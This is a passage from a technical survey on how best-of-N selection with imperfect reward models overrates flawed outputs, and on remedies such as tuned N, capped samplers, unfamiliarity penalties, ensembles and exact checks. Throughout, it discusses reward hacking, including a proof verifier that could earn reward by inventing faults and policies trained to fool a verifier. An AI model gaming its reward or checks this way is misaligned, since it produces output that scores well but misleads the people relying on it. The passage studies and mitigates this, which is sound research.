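A well-behaved policy is weak evidence that its reward model is accurate in general. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) showed this in simulated control tasks where the true reward was known. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues trained an agent and a reward model together. The agent acted, a simulated labeler compared segments of its behavior, the reward model learned from the comparisons, and the agent trained further. They then froze the reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

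One task was HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The researchers varied how long the first agent trained, up to 8 million steps, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. Longer training made the first agent better but made the new agents worse. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the comparisons from long training runs showed mostly good running, and that the reward model therefore learned little about the clumsy movements a new agent starts with.

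In a smaller task, the agent earned reward for staying in the inner of two rooms. The first agents rarely left it, so the comparisons hardly covered the outer room, and the reward model sometimes gave places there very high scores. Some new agents did much better than the first ones, but almost as many did much worse, with a true reward near zero. When the researchers averaged five reward models, every new agent did at least as well as its predecessor. The first agents had performed about equally well in both setups, so their behavior did not predict the difference.

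Best-of-N on the trained policy's own outputs is easier than training a new agent, because the candidates resemble the outputs compared in the reward model's training data. These failures therefore count against using the reward model with a new policy, or sampling so widely that the candidates no longer resemble that data, but they don't show that reusing it on the same policy will go wrong. They also may not apply to language models, because the tasks are simple and a language model is already competent when reinforcement learning starts, unlike an agent that starts from random weights. But McKinney and colleagues also cite a finding by Bai and colleagues that a language model's reward model predicted people's preferences less well between outputs that it scored highly, and best-of-N on a trained policy depends on those comparisons.

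*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) repeats the retraining test on reward functions that its method had corrected. New policies came close to the best possible performance in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In glucose monitoring, however, performance deteriorated when the new policy trained for many more steps than the researchers had used while correcting the reward, so they advise using the same number. A developer who selects outputs by their reward score after training also optimizes the reward further than the procedure that produced it did, though in a different way.

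### Keeping PPO's value model

PPO trains a value model along with the policy. Developers usually discard the value model after training, although it can score unfinished outputs. *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) used it to guide a Monte Carlo tree search over the trained policy's tokens. For each token, the method runs a set number of simulations, typically 50 in the sentiment task below, and favors the token that the search visited most.

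The table shows two of their tasks. In the first, the policy had to continue each prompt with text of the opposite sentiment. In the second, it had to avoid toxic language. The figure for the second task is the highest toxicity among 25 continuations for each prompt, averaged over prompts.

| Method | Positive sentiment achieved | Negative sentiment achieved | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling from the PPO policy | 52.4% | 65.3% | 0.188 |
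| Best-of-N, chosen by the value model | 51.5% | 65.6% | 0.178 |
| Tree search with the value model | 86.7% | 91.1% | 0.124 |

Further training on the same reward, for four times as many steps, did not match the search in the sentiment task. People also judged the searched text to have the desired sentiment more often (49% to 27% for positive texts and 47% to 29% for negative ones). But they found it less relevant to the topic (37% to 44% for positive texts and 30% to 50% for negative ones), so some of the gain in sentiment came with a loss of relevance that the automatic measure did not capture.

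The best-of-N result is odd because N was 50 for sentiment and about half of single samples succeeded. Even a mediocre scorer should have found a success for most prompts, unless the continuations of a prompt tended to succeed or fail together. The value model selected the outputs, not the reward model, so the comparison provides little evidence about best-of-N with the training reward.

Replacing the value model with the reward model inside the search lowered both the success rate and the fluency in the sentiment task. In a fourth task, writing helpful and harmless chatbot replies, the average reward was 1.72 with ordinary sampling, 1.70 when the reward model guided the search and 1.75 when the value model did. The value model thus adds information that the reward model lacks about how this policy tends to complete a partial output. This information makes the search more efficient, but the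 search still aims at the same reward and can't correct the reward's errors. By Liu and colleagues' simple estimate, 50 simulations per token also make generation about 100 times slower, though reusing parts of the tree reduces this.

### One step-level reward for training and selection

Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AIRL-S*, make the strongest case for planning from the start to use one reward model for both training and selection. Their method trains a process reward model alongside the policy, without labels for individual steps. The policy generates several solutions to each problem, and the method stores the correct ones as references. A discriminator learns to distinguish reasoning steps in these references from steps the policy currently generates, and its output becomes the reward for each step. The policy trains on an equal mix of this reward and a GRPO objective based on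 whether the final answer is correct. After training, the method uses the same reward to choose among the policy's solutions.

The method raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score on eight mathematics, science and coding benchmarks from 48.9 to 57.5 without any selection, about level with GPT-4o's 57.0. On the MATH500 benchmark, the policy scored 80.2 when trained with both final-answer and step rewards, compared with 79.4 with step rewards only and 76.6 with final-answer rewards only.

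The next table compares four ways of training the same starting model, with and without best-of-N. Two of them use fixed process reward models trained on labeled steps. PRIME derives its reward from the ratio of two models' probabilities. Scores are averages over three mathematics benchmarks.

| Source of the step reward | Policy alone | With best-of-N | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd (fixed) | 46.9 | 53.3 | 6.4 |
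| Llama-3.1 process reward model (fixed) | 50.7 | 57.6 | 6.9 |
| PRIME | 50.2 | 55.6 | 5.4 |
| AIRL-S | 55.3 | 61.3 | 6.0 |

AIRL-S scores highest with and without selection, but it gains less from selection than either policy trained with a fixed reward model. Selection shrinks its lead over the best alternative from 4.6 points to 3.7. The combined system scores highest because its policy is better, and these figures aren't evidence that using the same reward model for training and selection makes selection more effective.

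Comparing reward models on the same policy gives better evidence of how well each one selects. When the reward models chose among 64 solutions from each of four policies, the AIRL-S reward outperformed Math-Shepherd by 2.4% on average and EurusPRM-Stage2, another reward model, by 1.4%. Jin and colleagues also tested selection on Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL, a policy its developers had trained with step rewards, apparently from the same Math-Shepherd reward model.

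| Selector for the Math-Shepherd policy | AMC | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None, one answer | 7.2 | 28.6 |
| Math-Shepherd | 20.7 | 42.2 |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 21.8 | 43.4 |
| Llama-3.1 process reward model | 23.0 | 44.2 |
| AIRL-S | 24.1 | 46.6 |

Here Math-Shepherd, the reward model the policy was trained on, was the weakest of the four selectors, though selecting with it still gave most of the available improvement. Math-Shepherd was also the weakest, or tied for weakest, when it guided searches with Phi-4, a policy it wasn't used to train, so its rank here isn't evidence that reusing a training reward makes selection worse.

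Voting accounts for some of these gains. The default rule in AIRL-S gives each solution the score of its lowest-scoring step, adds up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer, and picks the answer with the highest total, so an answer can win because many solutions reach it. Jin and colleagues found that adding scores worked better than taking the single top-scoring solution, although using the scores also beat a plain majority vote. Developers can't count on voting to help with essays or conversations, where no two outputs share a final answer.

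### What the AIRL-S score ranks

The step reward has a form that raises a doubt about its use for selection:

r = log(D / (1 − D)) = f − log π

D is the discriminator's probability that a step came from the reference solutions, f is a learned score, and π is the policy's probability for that step. Once the policy's steps match the reference data, the best possible discriminator gives D = 1/2 for every step. The reward is then zero for every step, so it can't be used to rank outputs.

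In AIRL-S the match stays incomplete as long as the policy makes mistakes, because only correct solutions enter the store. Suppose the reference data consist of exactly the current policy's correct solutions and the discriminator is perfect. Write V(s) for the policy's chance of reaching a correct answer from a partial solution s, and V(q) for its chance from the bare question. The partial solution s then appears V(s)/V(q) times as often in the reference data as in the policy's output, so the reward for the step that completes s is

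r = log(V(s) / V(q))

This derivation, which is not in the paper, gives an ideal score equal to the logarithm of a value function, shifted by a constant for each problem. If the policy solves a problem half the time, a step that raises the chance of success to 90% scores 0.59, and a step that lowers it to 10% scores −1.61. These scores rank steps correctly. If the policy always solves the problem, all scores are zero, but no selector is needed.

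Real training will depart from this ideal. The store keeps some solutions from earlier versions of the policy, so the discriminator can also learn to recognize an older style. A more serious problem is that f has to cancel −log π, which is large. For a 100-token step whose tokens have a geometric mean probability of 80%, −log π is about 22. A 5% error in f then shifts the reward by about 1.1, more than the 0.59 that marks a very good step. As the policy improves and the true differences shrink, such errors affect the ranking more.

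The paper also doesn't specify which policy's probability enters the formula when the reward model scores another policy's solutions. If the selector uses f alone, it will tend to favor steps to which the trained policy assigns high probability. If it subtracts the other policy's log-probability, the score partly compares the two policies. Either score could rank solutions well, and the results suggest that the one used does. Ranking the same solutions by f, by log π and by the full reward would show which part is responsible for the good rankings.

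Unlike a frozen reward model, the one in AIRL-S keeps learning from newly checked final answers as the policy changes. This addresses the two main objections to reuse, missing information and outdated training data. AIRL-S can do this because programs can check answers in mathematics and code.

### DeepSeek's proof writer and verifier

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, November 2025) describes how one of DeepSeek-AI's models chooses among parallel attempts. The researchers trained a verifier that reads a mathematical proof, lists its faults and grades it 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematicians supplied the initial grades. The verifier could have earned full reward by giving the right grade while inventing faults, so the researchers trained a second model to check whether the faults it listed were real. After they added this check to the reward, the second model's average quality score for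 the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

The verifier then served as the reward model for a proof generator. In training, the generator writes a proof followed by its own assessment, and the reward is

0.76 × (grade of the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment)

provided that the output has the required format. The second part is high only if the generator's grade for itself agrees with the verifier's and the faults it reports are genuine. Admitting an error therefore earns more than claiming that a faulty proof is correct.

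At test time, the final generator writes proofs and selects among them itself, without the training verifier. For a hard problem, it writes 64 proofs and assesses each one 64 times. It keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average grades, pairs each with 8 assessments, and writes a revised proof for every pair. The process stops after 16 rounds or when a proof passes all 64 assessments.

Mathematicians graded the top-scoring proofs. The model solved five of the six problems in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. These grades are much better evidence than the paper's smaller tests, in which the DeepSeek verifier scored proofs from a generator it had been used to train.

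DeepSeek's selector is closely related to its training reward, because each generator started from a copy of the verifier and was trained to match its judgments. The system differs from simple reuse because the researchers retrained the verifier between rounds of training. New proofs exposed cases that the verifier sometimes missed. The researchers labeled these cases, with human help at first and automatically in the last two rounds, and used them for the retraining.

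Repeated assessment protects against random oversights. If each assessment had an independent 90% chance of missing a flaw, all 64 would miss it about once in 850 cases. Repetition doesn't help with a flaw that the model never recognizes, and a model that checks its own proofs may overlook the same flaws it overlooked when writing them. Shao and colleagues don't compare their selector with an independently trained one, so their results show that this kind of reuse can work very well, but not that it works better than using a separate selector.

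### Training the policy for the selection to come

Nakano and colleagues proposed adapting the training objective to best-of-N, and later researchers did so. Ordinary training improves the average output, but with good selection only one of the N candidates has to succeed. If a policy fails on a problem with probability p and the selector always recognizes a correct answer, best-of-N succeeds with probability

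1 − p^N

A small reduction in the failure rate p therefore counts N·p^(N−1) times as much as it does in ordinary training. With N = 32, this factor is about 17 for a problem that the policy fails 98% of the time and almost zero for one that it fails half the time. Training for best-of-N therefore concentrates on hard problems and does little to make the policy repeat one approach on easier ones.

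Chow and colleagues tested this with Gemma 2B, a small Google model. They trained it directly to raise the chance that at least one of 32 answers is correct. On the MATH benchmark, that chance rose from 60.0% to 67.0%, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning slightly lowered it. On a coding benchmark, the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts rose from 61.6% to 67.1% with the new training and fell to 59.8% with ordinary training. These results support Nakano and colleagues' suspicion that reinforcement learning leaves less variety to select from.

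With an imperfect selector, the best method had a learned verifier choose among 32 answers during training, as it would at deployment, but rewarded the policy based on whether the chosen answer was correct. This raised best-of-32 accuracy from 26.8% to 30.8% and single-answer accuracy from 22% to 26%. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the verifier's score as the reward did poorly. Chow and colleagues think this was probably due to reward hacking. Training for correctness without having the verifier choose answers helped less than the best method.

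They call it critical to train with the verifier that will select at test time. In their best method, the verifier selects among candidates in both training and deployment but never supplies the reward, so this isn't an endorsement of reusing a training reward model. The true answers teach the policy to avoid writing candidates that fool the verifier. To use this method, a developer needs a source of truth other than the verifier.

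In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) still train on the reward model's scores but transform them first. They prove that, for any fixed way of choosing outputs at deployment, the best policy solves the ordinary KL-penalized problem with some transformed reward. In practice, they replace each score with its percentile u, as a fraction, among 100 of the reference policy's answers to the same prompt, then use e^(10u) as the reward when outputs will be chosen by best-of-4. An answer at the 50th percentile gets 148, one at the 90th gets about 8,100 and one at the 99th about 20,000. The policy therefore gains most from occasionally producing an excellent answer, which suits best-of-4.

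The method raised the best-of-4 win rate against the original policy by up to 3% for helpful dialogue and up to 8% for summaries, compared with the best alternative training method. Wins were judged using a larger reward model, which agreed with human preferences in about 77% of cases. The method coordinates the use of the score in training and selection better than ordinary training does, but the underlying ranking is the same, so an answer that the reward model overrates is still overrated at both stages.

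Selection can also move entirely into training. In *Improving Math Reasoning through Value-guided Informative Search*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) mix ordinary answers with answers found by a value-guided search in each training group, so that the policy learns from whatever the search improved. They prove that choosing by exact values raises the expected verifier reward, and that this guarantee holds approximately if errors in the estimated values are bounded. The guarantee concerns the verifier's reward, so how much the policy really improves still depends on the verifier's accuracy.

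## Ways to limit reliance on the score

A developer who uses an imperfect reward model to choose outputs can select less strongly, penalize outputs of kinds the model saw little of in training, repair the model, or add evidence from another source. The first two methods can greatly reduce the damage, but they don't correct mistakes that the model makes consistently on ordinary outputs. Correcting those mistakes requires information that the score doesn't contain.

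### Stopping where true reward peaks

The simplest remedy is a smaller N. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, worked out how to find the best one. Let q(v) be the average true quality of outputs at percentile v of the reward model's ranking. The average true quality under best-of-N is then the integral of q(v) · N·v^(N−1), and it stops rising at the N for which

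∫₀¹ q(v) · (1 + N·log v) · v^(N−1) dv = 0

The factor 1 + N·log v is negative below the percentile e^(−1/N) and positive above it. Raising N therefore takes probability from outputs below that line and gives it to outputs above it. At N = 16 the line is at the 94th percentile, and at N = 1,000 it is at the 99.9th. Khalaf and colleagues call the N beyond which true reward falls while the score keeps rising the hacking threshold. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds it as follows:

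1. Score a set of outputs with both the reward model and a trusted standard, such as a stronger model that is too expensive to run on every output.
2. Convert the reward model's scores to percentiles.
3. Solve the equation numerically.

The same procedure tunes two other rules. One is soft best-of-N, described earlier, in which a developer can weaken selection by lowering the sharpness setting s while keeping N fixed. At the best s, higher scores among the returned outputs no longer go with higher true quality.

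The other rule, Best-of-Poisson, draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ for each prompt, adds 1, samples that many outputs and returns the highest-scoring one. This makes an output at percentile v (μv + 1)·e^(μ(v−1)) times as likely as before, which is close to the exponential form of the exact solution to the KL-penalized objective. If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence from the original model is at most 0.007 nats more than that solution's at the same average score. A developer can therefore imitate policies trained with different KL penalties by changing μ, without training them. Best-of-Poisson is near-optimal for the reward model's score, not for actual quality, so it also overoptimizes if μ is too large.

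In one test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy reward inversely related to the true reward among the top 5% of scores. When N was about 50 or more, well-tuned soft best-of-N achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N. They also trained small reward models on comparisons labeled by a larger one. Tuning found the peak in cases where the true reward rose and then fell. If the proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout, the best setting was s = 0, which ignores the score.

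These gains are measured against best-of-N with N set too high. A developer who knows the N at which output quality peaks can instead draw fewer samples, which takes less compute.

Khalaf and colleagues claim to prove that true reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. They describe reward hacking as inevitable, but their theorem includes the case in which true reward keeps improving. They also state the theorem for any bounded true reward, when it needs a further condition. Suppose outputs are good if their scores fall between the 90th and 99th percentiles or above the 99.99th, and bad otherwise. Best-of-N then returns a good output 71% of the time at N = 25, 6% at N = 500 and 99% at N = 50,000. The theorem does hold if true quality rises and then falls only once as the score increases, which is a reasonable assumption for many reward models but not a certainty.

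The need for true-reward data is a bigger obstacle. In the earlier example with a flaw in 1 output in 1,000, a calibration set of 500 outputs has a 61% chance of not containing the flaw. HedgeTune would then miss the peak at an N of about 31 and recommend the largest N the developer can run. A setting chosen for the average prompt may also be wrong for a particular prompt.

### Capping how far selection can go

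To separate the breadth of the search from the trust placed in the score, Huang and colleagues propose a sampler that aims to give each output the probability

π_ref(y | x) · max(0, (r(x, y) − λ)/β)

The sampler never returns outputs that score below the cutoff λ. Above λ, the multiplier grows linearly with the score instead of exponentially. A developer chooses β, and the sampler sets λ so that the probabilities sum to 1. This distribution maximizes the average score minus β times the χ² divergence, which penalizes large increases in the probability of rare outputs more heavily than KL divergence does. In practice, the sampler draws N outputs to estimate λ, then goes through samples one by one, accepting each with a probability proportional to its multiplier, and returns the first one it accepts.

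With a well-chosen β, the method's regret is at most of the order of e√C, where e is the reward model's typical error and C measures coverage. This matches the limit that applies to every selection method. For a fixed β, the guarantee holds for every N above a certain size. Huang and colleagues call this property scaling-monotonic, but they add that performance can still fall as N grows if it starts above the guaranteed level, though it can't fall below that level. The ideal β depends on e and C, which a developer usually doesn't know.

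On GSM8K with the weakest reward model, best-of-8,192 made Phi-3-Mini's accuracy 5.6% lower than with no selection, while the sampler made it 0.9% higher. With LLAMA-RM, which already selected well, the two methods were almost equal on all three benchmarks. Many of the other differences were within the margin of error. Huang and colleagues also used the best β for the sampler but a fixed N for best-of-N, so their results show that the sampler protects against a badly chosen N, but not that it beats best-of-N when N is chosen well. Sriraman and Block observe that best-of-N with a tuned N mostly did better than the sampler or needed fewer samples.

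Sriraman and Block propose a simpler rule that draws N samples, ranks them by score, and returns a random one from the top N/M. With N = 1,000 and M = 10, it returns one of the 100 highest-scoring samples. When N is large, the rule makes no output more than about M times as likely as it is under the policy. Taylor proposed a similar idea in 2016, the quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction of its options instead of taking the maximum.

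Leaving out constants, the rule's win rate falls short of the target policy's by at most

M · (pairwise error) + (the target's excess probability) + 1/N

where the excess is now the part of the target's probability above M times the reference policy's. N appears only in the last term, so a larger N can't weaken the guarantee. It also soon stops improving it, because the strength of selection depends on M. A developer has to tune M much as they would have tuned N, and Sriraman and Block expect best-of-N to remain the usual choice where this kind of stability isn't required.

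The next table applies these rules to the rare-flaw example. The settings limit the flaw to about ten times its usual frequency when flawed outputs score 1, the highest score other outputs can get. The last column shows what happens if flawed outputs score 2 instead.

| Rule | Samples | Flawed outputs returned | Average true quality | Flawed outputs returned if they score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
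| Best-of-N | 10 | 1% | 0.90 | 1% |
| Best-of-N | 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 | 63% |
| Soft best-of-N, s = 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 0.89 | 63% |
| χ² sampler, β = 0.02 | 1,000 | 1% | 0.92 | 6% |
| Random draw from the top tenth | 1,000 | 1% | 0.94 | 1% |

The capped rules avoid the collapse, but drawing a hundred times as many samples raises quality only from 0.90 to 0.94 at best. Soft best-of-N loses its protection if the flawed outputs have extreme scores, because its weights grow exponentially with the score. Converting scores to percentiles first, as HedgeTune does, prevents this. Drawing from the top tenth uses only the ranking, so the size of an undeserved score doesn't matter.

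### Marking down unfamiliar outputs

A cap treats two outputs with the same score alike, even if one is an ordinary answer and the other is unlike anything in the reward model's training data. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) describes a way to lower the score of the unfamiliar output. It adapts a reinforcement learning method that rewards an agent for visiting states where a trained network predicts badly, since poor predictions suggest that the state is new. The adapted method uses the prediction error as a penalty instead of a reward.

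They freeze the reward model and train a small second network, the predictor, to reproduce one of its internal layers on typical responses from the policy. This takes prompts but no quality labels. At deployment, the adjusted score is

r(x, y) − λ · ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

where T is the reward model's internal representation of the output, P is the predictor's attempt to reproduce it, and λ is now the weight of the penalty. The system returns the candidate with the highest adjusted score.

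Yu and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the policy and the OpenAssistant reward model. They trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K problems, so the other two benchmarks test it on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Reward model, best N | Reward model, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 | Both, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
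| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 22.1 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, combining the reward model's score with the penalty at N = 512 gives better results than the reward model alone at its best N. On the two harder benchmarks, the combination does much better than the reward model alone at N = 512, but worse than the reward model alone at a well-chosen N. The penalty alone does best on both of these benchmarks. It uses the reward model's internal features but not its score, so including the score made results worse on these tasks.

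Even on GSM8K, the penalty alone comes within a point of the combination, so most of the benefit comes from preferring typical answers. Part of this benefit may come from formatting. In one case the penalty moved a short, correct solution from 976th place among 1,000 candidates to 1st, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the solution's familiar, correctly formatted style. Preferring typical answers works well when the policy's usual answer is right, but it would work less well for picking an outstanding essay, which is likely to be unusual.

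Accuracy depends on what the predictor is trained to reproduce. When it had to reproduce a random network instead of the reward model's features, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%. Larger predictors had about half the error of small ones on the features they learned to reproduce, but were slightly worse at selecting outputs, probably because they could also reproduce the features of unfamiliar ones.

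The penalty misses overrated outputs that are common in the samples used to fit the predictor. If a policy often pads its answers and the reward model overrates padding, the predictor learns that padded answers are typical. This is a particular concern when developers have already trained the policy against the same reward model, because that training will have made some overrated outputs common. The penalty would then miss those outputs if the predictor were fitted to the trained policy's samples. Fitting it to samples from the reference policy might avoid this, but Yu and colleagues' experiments don't cover that case.

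### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same output. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores:

- the mean of the scores;
- the lowest score;
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance, which penalizes disagreement.

"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the true standard and much smaller reward models as proxies. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. The researchers flipped 25% of the labels in some runs to imitate disagreement among human labelers.

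With N up to 12,500, the lowest-score and variance rules showed no overoptimization, with or without flipped labels. Averaging the scores led to overoptimization when labels were flipped. Ensembles raised the final true reward over the average result for single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with flipped ones. These gains added to those from larger reward models and more data.

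Overoptimization was harder to prevent in training. With PPO, the lowest-score and variance rules reduced it, but eliminated it only after Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably limited the improvement. So an ensemble that is enough for selecting outputs may not be enough for training.

Why an ensemble helps, and where it stops helping, follows from splitting each member's error into a part that all members share and a part of its own. If the members' own errors are independent of one another, averaging k members leaves an error variance of

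σ²_shared + σ²_own / k

In the earlier example where quality and error were both normal with a standard deviation of 1, best-of-16 with a single reward model improved average quality by 1.25 standard deviations. If the models in an ensemble share half of their error variance, using five raises the improvement to 1.40, and an unlimited number would raise it to 1.44. If they shared none of their error, five would raise it to 1.61.

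Taking the lowest score in an ensemble of reward models, or penalizing variance among the scores, helps when the models disagree more about some outputs than others. Neither rule removes an error that all the models share. If every model overrates an output by the same amount, the variance is zero and the lowest score is as wrong as the highest. Five models that each have an independent 20% chance of overrating a particular flaw will all do so about once in 3,000 cases, but they will probably all overrate it if they learned from labelers who liked it.

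The reward models in Coste and colleagues' ensemble shared a pretrained network, prompts and labels, so they probably shared much of their error. But the flipped labels were random, and the experiment contained no consistent human bias of the kind that would fool a whole ensemble. Its results are therefore likely to be more favorable than those a developer would get with real preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

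### Uncertainty about each step

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, apply an ensemble to the scoring of reasoning steps. They separate a process reward model's own errors from those that arise because the policy in use differs from the one behind the training labels:

score − q₂ = (score − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

where q₁ is the success rate of the policy behind the labels and q₂ that of the policy now generating the answers.

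BayesianPRM attaches several scoring heads to one network. A second network learns from held-out examples how much to trust each head on a given partial solution. The method shifts weight toward the heads that give lower scores by multiplying each head's weight by e^(−score/b), where a smaller b means more caution. In an invented example, three equally trusted heads score one step 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and all score a second step 0.65. Under a plain average, the first step scores higher, 0.67 to 0.65. With b = 0.5, the first step falls to 0.58 and the second stays at 0.65.

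Qiao and colleagues tested the method on questions that combine images and text, with InternVL3-8B as the policy. The table shows average accuracy over four benchmarks.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer | 51.8% |
| Majority vote among 16 | 54.3% |
| Best-of-16, standard process reward model | 55.0% |
| Best-of-16, BetaPRM | 55.7% |
| Best-of-16, BayesianPRM | 56.5% |

BetaPRM is another method that models uncertainty. BayesianPRM beats majority voting, which needs no reward model, by 2.2 points. The standard process reward model beats voting by only 0.6 points on average and loses to it on two of the four benchmarks. Each method's results typically varied by about half a point to a point between training runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

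BayesianPRM improved calibration more than selection. It cut the average calibration error by 28%, from 0.257 to 0.186, and raised accuracy by 1.5 points over the standard process reward model. One likely reason is that lowering the scores of all the candidates for a prompt by a similar amount doesn't change their order. Many of the corrections may do this if the policy in use is simply weaker than the one used to produce the labels.

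### Retraining on the reward model's own failures

Developers can also find outputs that the reward model overrates and train it to score them lower. In adversarial training, they search for these outputs deliberately instead of waiting for selection or reinforcement learning to expose them. DeepSeek-AI's researchers did something related when they retrained their proof verifier on new proofs that it had sometimes misjudged.

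Retraining on new labels is the only change to the reward model described here that can remove a bias it learned from its original data, but the labels have to come from a source without that bias. If the original labelers preferred longer answers, asking them to judge the new examples will reinforce the preference. Yu and colleagues also note that developers can collect representative examples of good answers fairly easily, but can't list every way a bad answer might earn a high score. Each round of retraining also changes which outputs score highest, so developers have to search again for bad answers with high scores.

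### Evidence from outside the score

When several candidates can reach the same final answer, their agreement is evidence that doesn't depend on the reward model. A score-weighted vote, such as the default rule in AIRL-S, uses both agreement and scores by adding up the scores of all the candidates that give each answer. In an invented example, a policy writes 16 solutions to a problem whose correct answer is 12. The five solutions not shown have five other answers and low scores.

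| Final answer | Solutions | Average score | Total score | Total if every score rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 0.80 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| 15 | 6 | 0.40 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.97 |

Best-of-16 returns 20 because of one overrated solution. A majority vote returns 15, the policy's most common mistake, and the weighted vote returns 12. With scores between 0 and 1, one overrated solution can add at most 1 to an answer's total, so it rarely decides the weighted vote when many solutions agree.

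As the last column shows, adding 1 to every score changes the weighted vote's answer from 12 to 15. Bradley-Terry scores have an arbitrary zero point, so when a developer adds them up, the choice of zero determines how much the number of solutions counts. A verifier's probability of correctness is a better weight.

A weighted vote fails if the policy often makes a mistake that the reward model doesn't penalize. This can easily happen, particularly when developers have trained the policy against the reward model.

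An exact check gives stronger evidence. A proof checker or a set of software tests can examine the candidates in order of score until one passes. The score then affects only the order of checking, and a candidate that fails is rejected however high its score. If a check always detects the flaw in the example with the rare flaw, best-of-1,000 returns outputs with an average quality of about 0.999, compared with 0.37 without the check. This takes only two checks per prompt on average, because a batch of 1,000 contains an average of one flawed output. A larger N becomes useful again, because the check rejects the additional flawed outputs before they reach the user.

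The check has to be accurate, because repeated sampling also produces more wrong answers that could pass it. If a policy solves a programming task 1% of the time and the tests wrongly pass 5% of its incorrect programs, only 17% of the programs that pass are correct. Sampling until a program passes produces an answer nearly every time, but usually a wrong one. Most open-ended requests have no exact check, although a developer can often check part of an answer, such as whether the sources it cites exist.

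The table compares the remedies by the kind of error they address. "Shared bias" means a mistake that the reward model learned from its training data and makes on ordinary outputs.

| Remedy | Random error | Unfamiliar outputs | Shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned N, s or μ | Limits the damage | Limits the damage if the calibration data include such outputs | Limits the damage if the trusted standard lacks the bias |
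| χ² sampler or draw from the top fraction | Limits the damage | Limits how often rare overrated outputs appear | Slows the drift toward the bias but doesn't correct it |
| Penalty for unfamiliarity | Little effect | Main target | No effect, or makes it worse |
| Ensemble | Reduces the part that members don't share | Helps where members disagree | No effect |
| BayesianPRM | Reduces it | Helps where heads disagree | Little effect if all heads share the bias |
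| Retraining on failures | Little effect | Corrects the kinds that developers find | Corrects it if the new labels lack the bias |
| Score-weighted vote | Reduces it | Outvotes isolated cases | Fails if the policy often makes the same mistake |
| Exact check | Rejects bad outputs that it covers | Rejects bad outputs that it covers | Rejects bad outputs that it covers |
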